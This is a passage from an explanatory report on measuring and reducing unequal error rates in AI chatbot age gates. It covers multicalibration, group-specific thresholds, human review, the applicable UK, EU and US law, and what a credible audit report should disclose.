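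Another method, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues found that it reduced the average gap to 2.9 points, barely below the 3.0 points from balanced sampling alone. In the tests on altered photographs, again with 1% of the underage examples altered, GroupDRO raised one face model's worst result from 85% to 94% but lowered another's from 81% to 77%.

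*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compared constrained training with adjusting a classifier's scores after training. Constrained training could produce more accurate classifiers, but in most cases it couldn't reduce the gaps between groups as much. Adjusting scores is a simpler mathematical problem that a computer can solve exactly.

### Multicalibration

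*Multicalibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The table shows why checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. A classifier has given 400 users a score of 0.40, and each cell shows how many are minors:

| | Active mostly by day | Active mostly at night |
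|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Second-language writers | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Exactly 40% of the users in each row and each column are minors, so the score looks calibrated by language and by active hours. But it is too high for second-language writers who are active at night and too low for those who are active by day.

A multicalibration algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores in which the average score differs from the true share of minors by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts those scores to remove the difference, then repeats the search until it finds no more such differences. Here, it would move two cells to 0.30 and two to 0.50. If the threshold is 0.40, the gate stops restricting 200 users, 140 adults and 60 minors.

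The algorithm can correct scores only for groups it can identify from the data available at the time of the decision. If nothing in an account distinguishes dyslexic adults, the algorithm can't adjust their scores. The 2017 guarantee also covers only large groups, though meeting it involves little loss of accuracy. Multicalibrated scores can still produce unequal error rates, because calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ between groups.

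Multicalibration needs a lot of labeled data when the tolerated error is small. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of samples grows roughly with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many. Adding groups adds far less, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The paper also shows that measuring an existing predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than building a multicalibrated predictor. An auditor may therefore have to test a stated list of groups instead of verifying a company's claim about every possible group.

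Companies can use multicalibration on a large scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version that beat Platt scaling, a common way of recalibrating scores, on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. It also improved a standard measure of calibration for 86% of a larger set of more than 120 models. These results measure overall performance, not how much the gaps between groups shrank.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether unreliable labels can replace verified ones, which would help a company that mostly has birth dates users entered at sign-up. The researchers knew how the labels went wrong in their simulated test, but an age gate's operator would have to estimate how often minors in each group lie about their age.

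Multicalibrated scores can also be a starting point for equalizing error rates. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) presents a quick way to adjust these scores without retraining the model. On Pennsylvania census data, the method soon produced decisions that approximately met the chosen fairness constraints across overlapping groups defined by gender and race.

### Separate thresholds

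Imagine two groups of users, A and B. Minors' scores follow a bell curve centered on 2 in both groups. Adults' scores center on 0 in group A and on 0.5 in group B, perhaps because many of B's adults work nights. Every curve has a standard deviation of 1. Here are the results of five rules:

| Rule | A's adults wrongly restricted | A's minors missed | B's adults wrongly restricted | B's minors missed |
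|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1.5 for everyone | 6.7% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| B's threshold raised to 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| A's threshold lowered to 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Equalized odds | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Restrict anyone with at least a 20% chance of being a minor | 8.0% | 27.6% | 9.8% | 41.7% |

Suppose each group has 900 adults and 100 minors. Raising group B's threshold wrongly restricts 83 fewer adults but misses 19 more minors. That reduces total harm only if missing a minor is less than 4.3 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult. Lowering group A's threshold catches 15 more minors but wrongly restricts 83 more adults, which reduces total harm only if missing a minor is more than 5.5 times as bad.

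The error weights used earlier for the two imaginary gates therefore favor opposite changes. For teen mode with a working selfie check, a missed minor counted nine times as much as a wrongly restricted adult, which favors lowering A's threshold. For the pause that destroys an adult's work, a missed minor counted a quarter as much as a wrongly restricted adult, which favors raising B's threshold.

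Both changes equalize error rates for adults but not for minors. The algorithm by Hardt and colleagues equalizes both. The classifier separates minors from adults less well in group B, and no threshold can make up for that, so the algorithm makes A's error rates match B's. It gives a group two thresholds, restricts everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random for the users in between. If B's threshold stays at 1.5, the company could match B's error rates by restricting everyone in A who scores above about 1.61, plus a random 11% of the rest of A.

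To set these thresholds, the company needs a sample of users whose ages and groups it knows. After that, it needs only each user's score and group, and it doesn't have to retrain the classifier. But the method makes some decisions at random, so two adults in A with the same score can get different treatment. The randomness isn't necessary if the company wants to equalize only one of the error rates.

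The method in the last row of the table applies the same standard of evidence to everyone. If 10% of each group are minors, a score of 1.5 means a 23% chance of being a minor in A but only 14% in B, so the common threshold restricted people in B on weaker evidence. Requiring a 20% chance in both groups puts the thresholds at about 1.41 for A and 1.79 for B. This nearly eliminates the gap in error rates between adults in the two groups, although the rule doesn't aim to. However, the gate then misses many more of B's minors than of A's.

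All four alternatives to the common threshold require knowing who belongs to B. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines this problem. If the company recognizes only 60% of B's adults and gives them the threshold of 2, the group's false restriction rate falls to 10.4% instead of 6.7%. If it asks users to state their group, minors have a reason to claim they belong to B, because half of them would then avoid restriction. Thresholds that depend on a legally protected characteristic may also be unlawful.

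### Levelling down

The equalized odds rule leaves group B as it was under the common threshold. It wrongly restricts 83 more of A's adults and catches no additional minors. This is levelling down, since it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), blame the habit of defining fairness as narrowing the gap between groups while preserving as much of the original accuracy as possible. A company that can't improve its scores for B can satisfy that definition by making worse decisions about A.

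Lowering A's threshold to 1 also hurts A's adults without helping B's. It catches 15 more of A's minors, which may justify restricting the 83 adults. But B's minors have the same claim to protection, and under this rule the gate misses them almost twice as often as A's. Extending the threshold of 1 to B would protect B's minors equally, but it would wrongly restrict 30.9% of B's adults, and the gap between A's and B's adults would return.

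Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a standard that every group must reach instead of requiring equal rates. Suppose the gate may wrongly restrict no more than 10% of any group's adults. Group A already meets this limit, so its treatment doesn't change. Raising group B's threshold to about 1.78 brings B within the limit, but the gate then misses 41% of B's minors. If the company also promises to miss no more than 35% of minors in any group, no single threshold for B can satisfy both limits. The company would have to find better data or add another check, but it wouldn't have to treat group A worse in the meantime.

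### A second check before restricting

A company can respond to a high score by asking for proof of age, and restrict only users who don't provide it. Unlike with recourse, adults keep unrestricted AI behavior while they complete the check. The request needs a deadline, or minors could ignore it and stay unrestricted.

Suppose a selfie check passes 90% of adults and 10% of minors in both groups:

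| | Restrict above 1.5 without a check | Check above 1.5 | Check above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults asked for a selfie, of 1,800 | 0 | 203 | 420 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 203 | 20 | 42 |
| Minors missed, of 200 | 62 | 76 | 49 |

Adding the selfie check at the same threshold lets some minors through. But because the check makes false restrictions rarer, the company can lower the threshold to 1, where both errors are less common than they were without the check. The drawback is that adults are asked for selfies, and B's adults get about twice as many requests as A's. The benefit would be smaller if adults the classifier misjudges also tend to fail the selfie check, as 19-year-olds might.

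For misuse classifiers, the second check can be a person. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that uncertain cases in poorly served languages go to reviewers who speak the language, instead of being acted on automatically. This requires knowing the language of the message but not the user's identity. The company has to pay the reviewers, and users wait longer and may have a stranger read their messages. Human review also won't catch mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence.

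### A milder or shorter restriction

The company can also make each mistake less harmful without reducing the number of mistakes. It might block only sexual roleplay for users who score between 1 and 2, and reserve the full teen mode for those above 2. In the example, the full restriction would then apply to 2.3% of A's adults and 6.7% of B's, down from 6.7% and 15.9%. Another 14% of A's adults and 24% of B's would lose only sexual roleplay. Minors with middling scores would lose some protection.

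The relative gap in full restrictions grows. B's adults were 2.4 times as likely as A's to get the full teen mode under the common threshold, and they are now 2.9 times as likely. An audit should therefore report each level of restriction separately.

Shortening a restriction works best against errors that don't recur. If teen mode ends after 30 days unless the user's recent activity still looks like a minor's, a father who helped with one school project would spend a month in it, but a nurse on permanent night shifts could spend the whole year. The time limit would reduce the total time adults spend in teen mode but increase night workers' share of it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on milder or shorter restrictions, so a company that adopts one should measure how long adults in each group spend under it.

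### Testing again after every update

A gap that the company has closed can return when it retrains the classifier, even on the same data. Kim and colleagues trained each version of their filter 10 times, changing only the random starting conditions. With 99.5% of the prompts in standard English, the gap averaged 5.2 points across the runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Some filters had almost no gap and others had a large one. A company could train several versions and keep the fairest, but it would need to test that version again on new data, because its small gap on the first test may have been due to chance.

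A better model can also bring little improvement for some groups. For example, the larger moderation models that Sabadin and colleagues tested were barely better than the small one in Arabic and Hindi. Gaps can also move to new groups, as happened when a face-estimation company greatly reduced its errors for African boys but not for East Asian boys.

Before releasing an update, the company can run the old and new gates on the same accounts without acting on the new gate's decisions. Suppose it does this for 2,000 confirmed adults who work nights. Both gates restrict 60 of them, only the old gate restricts another 20, and only the new one restricts another 50. The false restriction rate has risen from 4% to 5.5%, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Comparing the gates on the same people makes the change much easier to detect than drawing a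 separate sample for each gate.

The company should repeat the test for minors, since Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection from abuse. It should also set the threshold again, because a score of 0.40 may mean something different in the new model.

A gate's errors can change without an update. Teenagers don't keep school hours in the summer holidays, so a gate that uses time of day as a signal could pass its audit in March and make different mistakes in July. A company that uses such a gate needs at least one test in term time and one in the holidays.

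## Legal duties and what an audit report must show

A company that has measured a gap in error rates between groups may have to defend it to a regulator, a court or its users. As of December 2026, no general law in the UK, the EU or the US appears to set a maximum gap for an AI company's gate. The company's legal duties come from laws on discrimination, personal data and child safety, while most of the detail about fairness is in guidance and voluntary standards.

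| | Binding, where it applies | Guidance or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Equality Act 2010, Online Safety Act 2023, data protection law | Ofcom's guidance on age checks |
| EU | Digital Services Act, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), AI Act | European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors |
| US | Disability and civil rights law, consumer protection law, state laws on chatbots and minors | NIST's tests |
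| International | Only what a law or contract adopts | ISO and IEEE standards |

### The United Kingdom

The most specific official advice on fairness in age checks is the *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) from Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. The guidance has four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. To meet the fairness criterion, a company that uses AI should train and test it on data that reflect the diversity of its users. It should also compare outcomes and errors across characteristics such as race and sex, and satisfy itself that the check doesn't produce "significant bias".

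Ofcom doesn't define a significant bias. An auditor also shouldn't apply Ofcom's definition of error parity literally, because it describes a method as potentially fair if it produces "equal numbers of errors for different groups". A gate that wrongly restricted 100 of 1,000 disabled adults and 100 of 50,000 other adults would meet that description, even though its error rates would be 10% and 0.2%. The definition also counts false and missed restrictions together. Ofcom's other measure, outcome parity, is the same as demographic parity, and a gate that makes no errors can still fail it.

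The fairness criterion covers only the internal workings of a check. Ofcom's separate accessibility principle covers people who lack an accepted ID, and Ofcom advises companies to consider offering several methods. Some of the methods it lists need no camera, such as asking a bank or a mobile network to confirm that the user is an adult. A company could offer these to blind users who can't complete a selfie check.

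Few companies seem able to show how their age checks perform for different groups. Ofcom questioned online services about these checks for its *Report on the use of age assurance*, published in July 2026. Sixteen mentioned demographic testing, but only two supplied accuracy figures by group. Several relied on their suppliers' tests without giving details of the data behind them. Ofcom also found that many services had not fully set up appeals for wrongly restricted users. It told services to track the share of appeals they uphold, though this measure leaves out people who never appeal.

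According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to its user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service.

Two Acts passed in April 2026 gave ministers powers that they are expected to use to regulate chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualized content and stop other chatbots from offering children sexual roleplay. It also plans to require breaks for under-18s, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). These plans will give companies more reasons to separate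 adults from minors, and so more chances to mistake adults for minors.

They may also change which checks companies use. Ofcom's list of methods that can be highly effective doesn't include predicting age from behavior, although the list isn't exhaustive. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that Ofcom doubts such systems could enforce a ban on under-16s when people first join a social media service. If companies switch to selfies and IDs, night workers may benefit, but people who can't use a camera or have no ID may be worse off.

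The Equality Act is binding whether or not the Online Safety Act covers the chatbot, although it is less certain to apply to companies with no presence in Britain. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which happens when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it. Protected characteristics include race, sex, disability, religion and gender reassignment. Race includes national origin, so a gate that misclassifies second-language writers could fall under the Act. Night work isn't protected, but a gate that misclassifies night workers could still put a protected group at a disadvantage if its members work nights more often.

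To justify the disadvantage, the company must show that the gate is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Protecting children is clearly legitimate, so the dispute would probably be about proportionality. If an audit shows that dropping one signal would shrink the gap without missing more minors, the company would struggle to defend keeping that signal.

The Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Service providers must anticipate the need for these adjustments, so a company can't wait for a blind user to complain before considering an alternative to a selfie. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on factors such as cost and practicality.

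### The European Union

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect them. The European Commission's guidelines on this duty aren't binding in themselves. According to Lueks and colleagues, the guidelines' criteria for age checks are accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. If two methods work about equally well, the platform should choose the less intrusive one. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, so a service that offers private conversations with a chatbot doesn't obviously qualify.

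The GDPR applies more widely because every age gate processes personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

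A pause that destroys an adult's work is more likely to count as a significant effect than a few minutes in teen mode. If Article 22 applies, a selfie check doesn't meet the duty to provide human intervention, because software makes that decision too. An auditor should find out whether a person with the power to reverse the restriction reviews the case. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the auditor should also check which version is in force. Britain has replaced it with looser rules, but these still let people contest significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention.

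The EU changed its AI Act in July 2026 to make bias easier to measure. The GDPR gives special protection to sensitive data, including data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Under Article 4a, which European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, companies can exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. A company must meet six conditions:

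- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
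- The company records why it needed the data.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Article 4a permits companies to test these systems, so a company that says EU law prevents it from measuring bias is probably overstating the obstacle. The article doesn't require companies to run such tests, whether on age gates or on other systems in this category.

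The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems' data to be examined for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that for the categories listed in the Act's Annex III, this duty now starts on December 2, 2027, instead of in August 2026. One category is biometric software that sorts people by sensitive or protected attributes. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear whether software that estimates age from faces belongs in this category.

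Predicting age from chat habits is an even less obvious fit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of biometric data includes data from technical processing of "behavioural characteristics". Typing rhythm might qualify, but including the topics someone discusses would be a stretch.

### The United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits businesses open to the public from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. It also requires these businesses to make reasonable modifications. A selfie check that blind adults can't complete seems to be such a criterion, but the ADA was written in 1990 for places such as shops and theaters, and federal courts disagree about whether it covers a website with no connection to a physical place. A blind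 person locked out of a chatbot could therefore have a strong argument in one part of the country and none in another. The law is clearer when a public university provides the chatbot, because other parts of disability law cover public bodies and organizations that receive federal money.

Race discrimination law has gaps too. The federal ban on discrimination in public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to online services. Another federal law, Section 1981, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, which could include a chatbot subscription. But the person suing must prove that the discrimination was intentional, and unequal error rates usually aren't enough to prove intent.

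Disparate impact is the closest American equivalent of indirect discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed federal statutes or state civil rights laws. A company that stopped measuring gaps in error rates because of the order could still face a private lawsuit or a state investigation.

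State laws on chatbots mostly concern protections for minors. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The law doesn't require equal error rates for adults or specify whether a high score from an age classifier counts as knowing that someone is a minor. New York's proposed rules would limit how often an age check mistakes minors of each age for adults, but a company could meet those limits and still misjudge some groups far more often than others.

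### What the standards add

ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard for age checks, was still a draft when Guest and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, but ISO published it later that year. It gives a framework for describing an age check, including its performance, privacy and security. IEEE 2089.1, from 2024, covers online age verification and grades checks by how much confidence they provide. IEEE 7003, also from 2024, covers bias in algorithms generally and calls for developers to document the groups a system affects and the risks to them.

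These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them, but they can give a company and its supplier shared terms. A certificate covers what the certifier tested, which may be the supplier's software with a buffer that the company doesn't use. Ofcom treats certification as useful evidence but warns that it doesn't automatically make a company compliant.

### Whether thresholds may differ by group

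Giving one group a higher threshold can reduce its false restrictions, but it means treating people differently because of their group. In Britain, a threshold that depended on a user's race or sex would normally be direct discrimination, which a company can't justify by showing that it was proportionate. There is a narrow exception for positive action to overcome a disadvantage. Treating disabled people more favorably, however, isn't unlawful discrimination against everyone else.

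The EU's equality directives take a similar approach to race and sex. Data protection law adds another obstacle, because the company would need to use sensitive data in each decision. Article 4a lets a company use such data to find and correct bias, but the company must then delete it. This rule suits a test or a round of retraining much better than a permanent threshold based on each user's ethnicity.

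Setting different thresholds by race would also be very risky in the US, because it would supply the evidence of intent that a Section 1981 lawsuit needs. In 1991, Congress banned employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. The ADA, by contrast, doesn't let people without disabilities sue because disabled people received better treatment.

A threshold that depends on working hours or on how long an account has existed is easier to defend because neither is a protected characteristic, but it could still amount to indirect discrimination if it disadvantages a protected group. In most cases, a company would be legally safer if it used group data only to find the problem and then made a change that applied to everyone, such as removing a misleading signal or offering another way to prove age.

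### Measuring disparities while collecting less data

Data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which seems to conflict with asking people about their disabilities or ethnicity. The conflict is sharpest in the most private systems. Rescorla and colleagues describe age checks that run on the user's device, some of which use cryptography to prove that a person is old enough without identifying them. A company that uses such a check learns almost nothing about the people who fail it, so it can't calculate error rates by group from its own records.

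A company can collect sensitive data from a sample of users instead of from all of them. Distinguishing a false restriction rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 adults per group, so a company with 100 million users might need health data from only about 2,280 of them to compare disabled adults with others. The company can keep the sample-size calculation as a legal record of why it needed that many people and no more. Some important groups can be compared without sensitive data, because a person's working hours and sex aren't normally sensitive data under the GDPR.

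A company that relies on Article 4a may have trouble involving an outside auditor, because it is not allowed to give any other party access to the sensitive data. The auditor could write the analysis, have the company's staff run it and receive only the group totals, but having to trust the company's data would weaken the audit. Recruiting volunteers who explicitly consent to share their data with the auditor avoids that problem, although volunteers may not be typical users. Under the deletion rule, the company also can't keep individual records for the next audit, but it can keep anonymous counts.

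National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting the permission to cases where using sensitive data was strictly necessary. British law separately lets organizations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. It doesn't let them use the data for decisions about particular people, so a company could use the data to measure a gap in error rates but not to set individual users' thresholds.

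### What an adequate report contains

No law prescribes the following list. It combines what a regulator or court would need to know with what a reader needs to check the figures:

1. The gate. Name the classifier, its version and supplier, the countries where it runs, and the dates of the test.
2. The decision. Say what triggers the restriction, what users lose, and whether the test covered the whole gate or only one part, such as the selfie software.
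3. The groups. List them, including any that were too small to give a result. Explain whether people stated their group or the auditor inferred it, and how often the inference was wrong.
4. The true answers. Say how the auditor established each person's age or purpose, and for what share of each group this was impossible.
5. Both error rates. Give the false and missed restriction rates for each group, with the counts and 95% intervals. For minors, give the missed restriction rate for each year of age.
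6. Missing results. Count the people who got no result, gave up partway or refused a check, and say how the gate treated them.
7. Lasting restriction. Give the share of each group's entitled users who were still restricted after a day, a week and a month.
8. Thresholds and changes. State the threshold and any buffer, and list every change to the classifier, the threshold or the recourse steps since the last audit. Report the old and new results side by side.

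A company may want to keep an exact threshold secret so that minors can't evade it. It can give the threshold to the auditor and publish the resulting error rates. The audit report should also name the auditor, whoever paid for the audit, and anyone who could change the text before publication.

If the report highlights the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, it should also state how large a gap chance alone would produce, because Sabadin and colleagues found that the usual bootstrap interval for this figure is unreliable.

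### A report that claims 98% accuracy

A chatbot company could publish this summary of its audit: "We tested our age system on 50,000 users. It was 98% accurate, with no significant bias across demographic groups. Anyone who disagrees with a result can verify their age." All three sentences could be true even if the system treats some adults very badly.

Suppose the 50,000 users were 49,000 adults and 1,000 minors. A gate that restricted nobody would also have scored 98%. The company's gate made 1,000 mistakes, wrongly restricting 600 adults and missing 400 minors. Its false restriction rate was 1.2%, but its missed restriction rate was 40%. A parent who read the summary would probably not guess that the gate missed two in five minors.

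The company also left out 2,500 accounts because they had too little history for the classifier to score. It had put them all in teen mode by default, and a follow-up found that 2,400 belonged to adults. With these accounts included, accuracy falls to 93.5%. The table separates adults who write in a second language from the others:

| | Second-language adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted, scored accounts only | 120 of 2,000 (6.0%) | 480 of 47,000 (1.0%) |
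| Wrongly restricted, all accounts | 520 of 2,400 (21.7%) | 2,480 of 49,000 (5.1%) |
| Still restricted after a month | 260 of 2,400 (10.8%) | 496 of 49,000 (1.0%) |

The 95% intervals for the first row are about 5.0% to 7.1% and 0.9% to 1.1%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company could still have found "no significant bias" by comparing only 100 adults from each group, because a difference of six wrongful restrictions to one wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It could also have reported that finding if it had compared only men with women and not checked language.

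Even with the offer to verify their age, second-language adults were almost 11 times as likely as other adults to remain restricted after a month. Of the 260 second-language adults still restricted, 40 had failed the age check, 150 had started it and given up, and 70 had refused to provide a selfie or ID. If the company counted only failed checks, it would report a lasting restriction rate of 1.7% for this group instead of 10.8%.

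The summary leaves out four other things that could each undermine the 98%:

| Omission | What it could conceal |
|---|---|
| Which decision the company tested | The figure comes from a supplier's test of selfie software, while a different classifier decides whom to restrict. |
| Source of the true ages | The company used birth dates from sign-up, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 and got full behavior counted as a correct decision. |
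| Version and date | The company has since retrained the classifier, and its errors have moved to another group. |
| Threshold and changes | The company lowered the threshold after the test, so it now restricts many more adults. |

A summary like this can also create a legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products. In 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Neither case concerned an age gate, but the imaginary company's summary makes the same kinds of claim about bias and accuracy.
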